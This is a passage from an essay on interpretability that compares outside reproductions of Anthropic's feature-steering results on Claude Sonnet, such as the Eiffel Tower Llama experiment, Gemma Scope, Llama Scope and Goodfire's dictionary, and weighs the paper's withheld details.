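When a reader asked how he had evaluated the dictionary, Pauls replied that he had used a simple approach because choosing metrics was an open research question on which he could have spent several more months. His project is good evidence that one person can carry out the method on a small model, but much weaker evidence that the resulting features are as good as the ones Anthropic described.

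Another researcher in the same discussion had trained autoencoders on embeddings of scientific abstracts. Their team also found that the lowest achievable loss followed a power law, and they eliminated dead features with an auxiliary loss.

The most careful reproduction of the Golden Gate Bridge demo appeared 18 months after the original, in *The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025). Louapre, who works at the open-model host Hugging Face, says he knew of no earlier public reproduction. He used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a feature that Neuronpedia labels "Eiffel Tower", taken from a public dictionary of 131,072 features. The feature is from layer 15 of 32, roughly the same relative depth that Anthropic had studied in Sonnet.

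Finding a good strength was difficult because the right value depended on the prompt:

| Strength added | "Who are you?" | A request for business ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | The model claims to be a large metal structure | No obvious effect |
| 11 | Repetitive gibberish | A clear mention of the Eiffel Tower |

The feature's highest activation in the training data was 4.77. Anthropic's clamps of 5 to 10 times the maximum would be strengths of about 24 to 48, but Louapre got gibberish almost every time he went above 20. The best strength was about twice the maximum. He couldn't explain why much stronger clamps had worked on Sonnet.

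Sonnet may have been more robust because it was larger, or its feature may have been cleaner. The same multiple may also have been a gentler push in Sonnet. In layer 15 of Llama, a typical activation has a length of about 15, and the best steering vector was roughly half as long. A clamp at 10 times the maximum would add a vector about three times as long as the activation. If the bridge feature's maximum was much smaller relative to Sonnet's activations, the same clamp would have changed them less. The Sonnet team scaled the activations to a typical length of about √D, but Anthropic kept the model's size secret. Without D, outsiders can't convert "10×" into a fraction of that length, so they can't tell whether the strength of the clamp explains the failed reproduction.

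Louapre then tested the best strength on 400 instructions, using the same three scores as AxBench. The steered model averaged 0.44 out of 2 overall, compared with 1.67 for an unsteered model told to mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer. The steered model averaged 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following the instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of those three averages would be about 1.0. The overall score was much lower because individual answers often did well on one measure and badly on another, as one would expect if each prompt needs a different strength.

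Clamping the feature produced more references to the tower than adding a fixed vector did, with no loss of fluency, although AxBench had found the opposite for Gemma. Sampling less randomly and penalizing repeated words made the text more fluent. AI Weirdness tried the finished model and found that it mentioned the tower most when the request was open-ended, such as one for funny pickup lines.

Louapre expected steering several features at once to help more than it did. He found 19 Eiffel Tower features across seven layers, chose eight from the middle layers, and used an automated search to set their strengths. The result was only slightly better than with one feature. This is weak evidence against Templeton and colleagues' guess that a single feature must be clamped to an extreme value because the features usually active with it are inactive. The eight features may have duplicated one another,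 or the search may have missed the best settings.

Louapre reproduced the effect, but someone who knew only the published Sonnet transcripts would probably have expected this to be much easier. The experiment covered only one concept in one small model, so it can't show how hard steering is in general, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that features can outperform simple baselines.

### What the larger dictionaries confirm

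OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 is the closest match in scale. It supports Anthropic's claims about large models and scaling laws, though many of its features had no clear meaning and far fewer were dead than in Anthropic's dictionaries. GPT-4 is also a closed model, so outsiders cannot repeat either result. The agreement is still some evidence, because two competing companies with different methods are unlikely to have made the same mistakes.

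Work on open models provides evidence that others can check. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a collection of dictionaries for Gemma 2, some with about a million features. Its dictionaries confirm that the method finds many interpretable features, but outside researchers also found absorption and poor sensitivity in them. Llama Scope is a suite of 256 autoencoders for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, with dictionaries of about 32,000 and 128,000 features covering every layer. Its developers found that larger dictionaries split existing features and also contain new ones, which is consistent with the earthquake features in Sonnet's larger dictionaries.

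The largest open language model discussed here is Llama 3.3 70B. The interpretability company Goodfire wrote in *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* that, to its knowledge, this was the most capable openly available model with interpretability tools. Goodfire trained its dictionary on layer 50 and reported 121 active features per token, compared with 91 for a similar dictionary on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Both figures are below the upper limit of 300 reported for Sonnet's dictionaries. Llama 3.3 70B might be much smaller than Sonnet, about the same size, or much larger.

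Two of Anthropic's more striking findings have less outside support. The first is that a concept needs a frequency of about one over the number of living features to get its own feature. None of the open work described above tested this on a family of dictionaries as large as Sonnet's. The second is that features trained only on text also fire on images. Researchers can't test this on Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.3 70B, which don't accept images.

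### How much the secrecy should count

The best argument for withholding these details is that Anthropic, which was selling access to Sonnet in May 2024, would probably have published nothing if the only alternative had been to publish everything. Nobody would then have known whether the method worked on a commercial model. Releasing the weights would also have been irreversible, and anyone could have used them to remove Sonnet's safeguards. Anthropic published enough about the method that other people were able to try it elsewhere.

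This argument is strong for the model's weights and weaker for the smaller details. It's hard to see how the units on a plot of autoencoder loss could help anyone cause harm, except by helping a competitor build better models. Those details also lose competitive value over time. Templeton and colleagues kept the same sentence about what they were withholding and why when they released the preprint version in May 2026, ten months after Sonnet's retirement.

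Neither reason explains some of the most serious omissions, such as the success rate for steering and the figure for loss recovered. Publishing these numbers would not reveal the model's size. Leaving them out would matter less for an open model, because any reader could measure them.

Results that others can't repeat deserve less weight mainly because readers can't tell how often the method failed. If a team tries to steer with 40 features and succeeds with eight, a paper that shows only those eight looks the same as one from a team that succeeded every time. With an open model, a reader can check by trying a few more features. People working with public models and dictionaries found most of the measured faults in sparse autoencoders, including absorption and the part of the reconstruction error that larger dictionaries don't fix. So the lack of similar reports about Sonnet is hardly evidence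 that its dictionaries are free of those faults.

Some of the paper's claims deserve more doubt than others. Several groups have also used autoencoders to find interpretable features in large models that anyone can download, so that finding no longer depends on Anthropic's word. But results from Llama can't confirm the paper's claims about what Sonnet associates with its own role as an assistant, because those claims are about Sonnet alone.

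Anthropic could also have let the public use Sonnet's features through an online service without releasing the model's weights. Goodfire did this for Llama 3.3 70B, arguing that people can understand the details of a technology only by using it, and Anthropic itself offered one feature for one day with Golden Gate Claude. Anthropic would have had to block features that weaken the model's safeguards, such as the one for scam emails. But if the service had shown which features fire on a user's text and let the user clamp the harmless ones, outsiders could have tested many of the paper's labels and steering claims for as long as Sonnet was in use.
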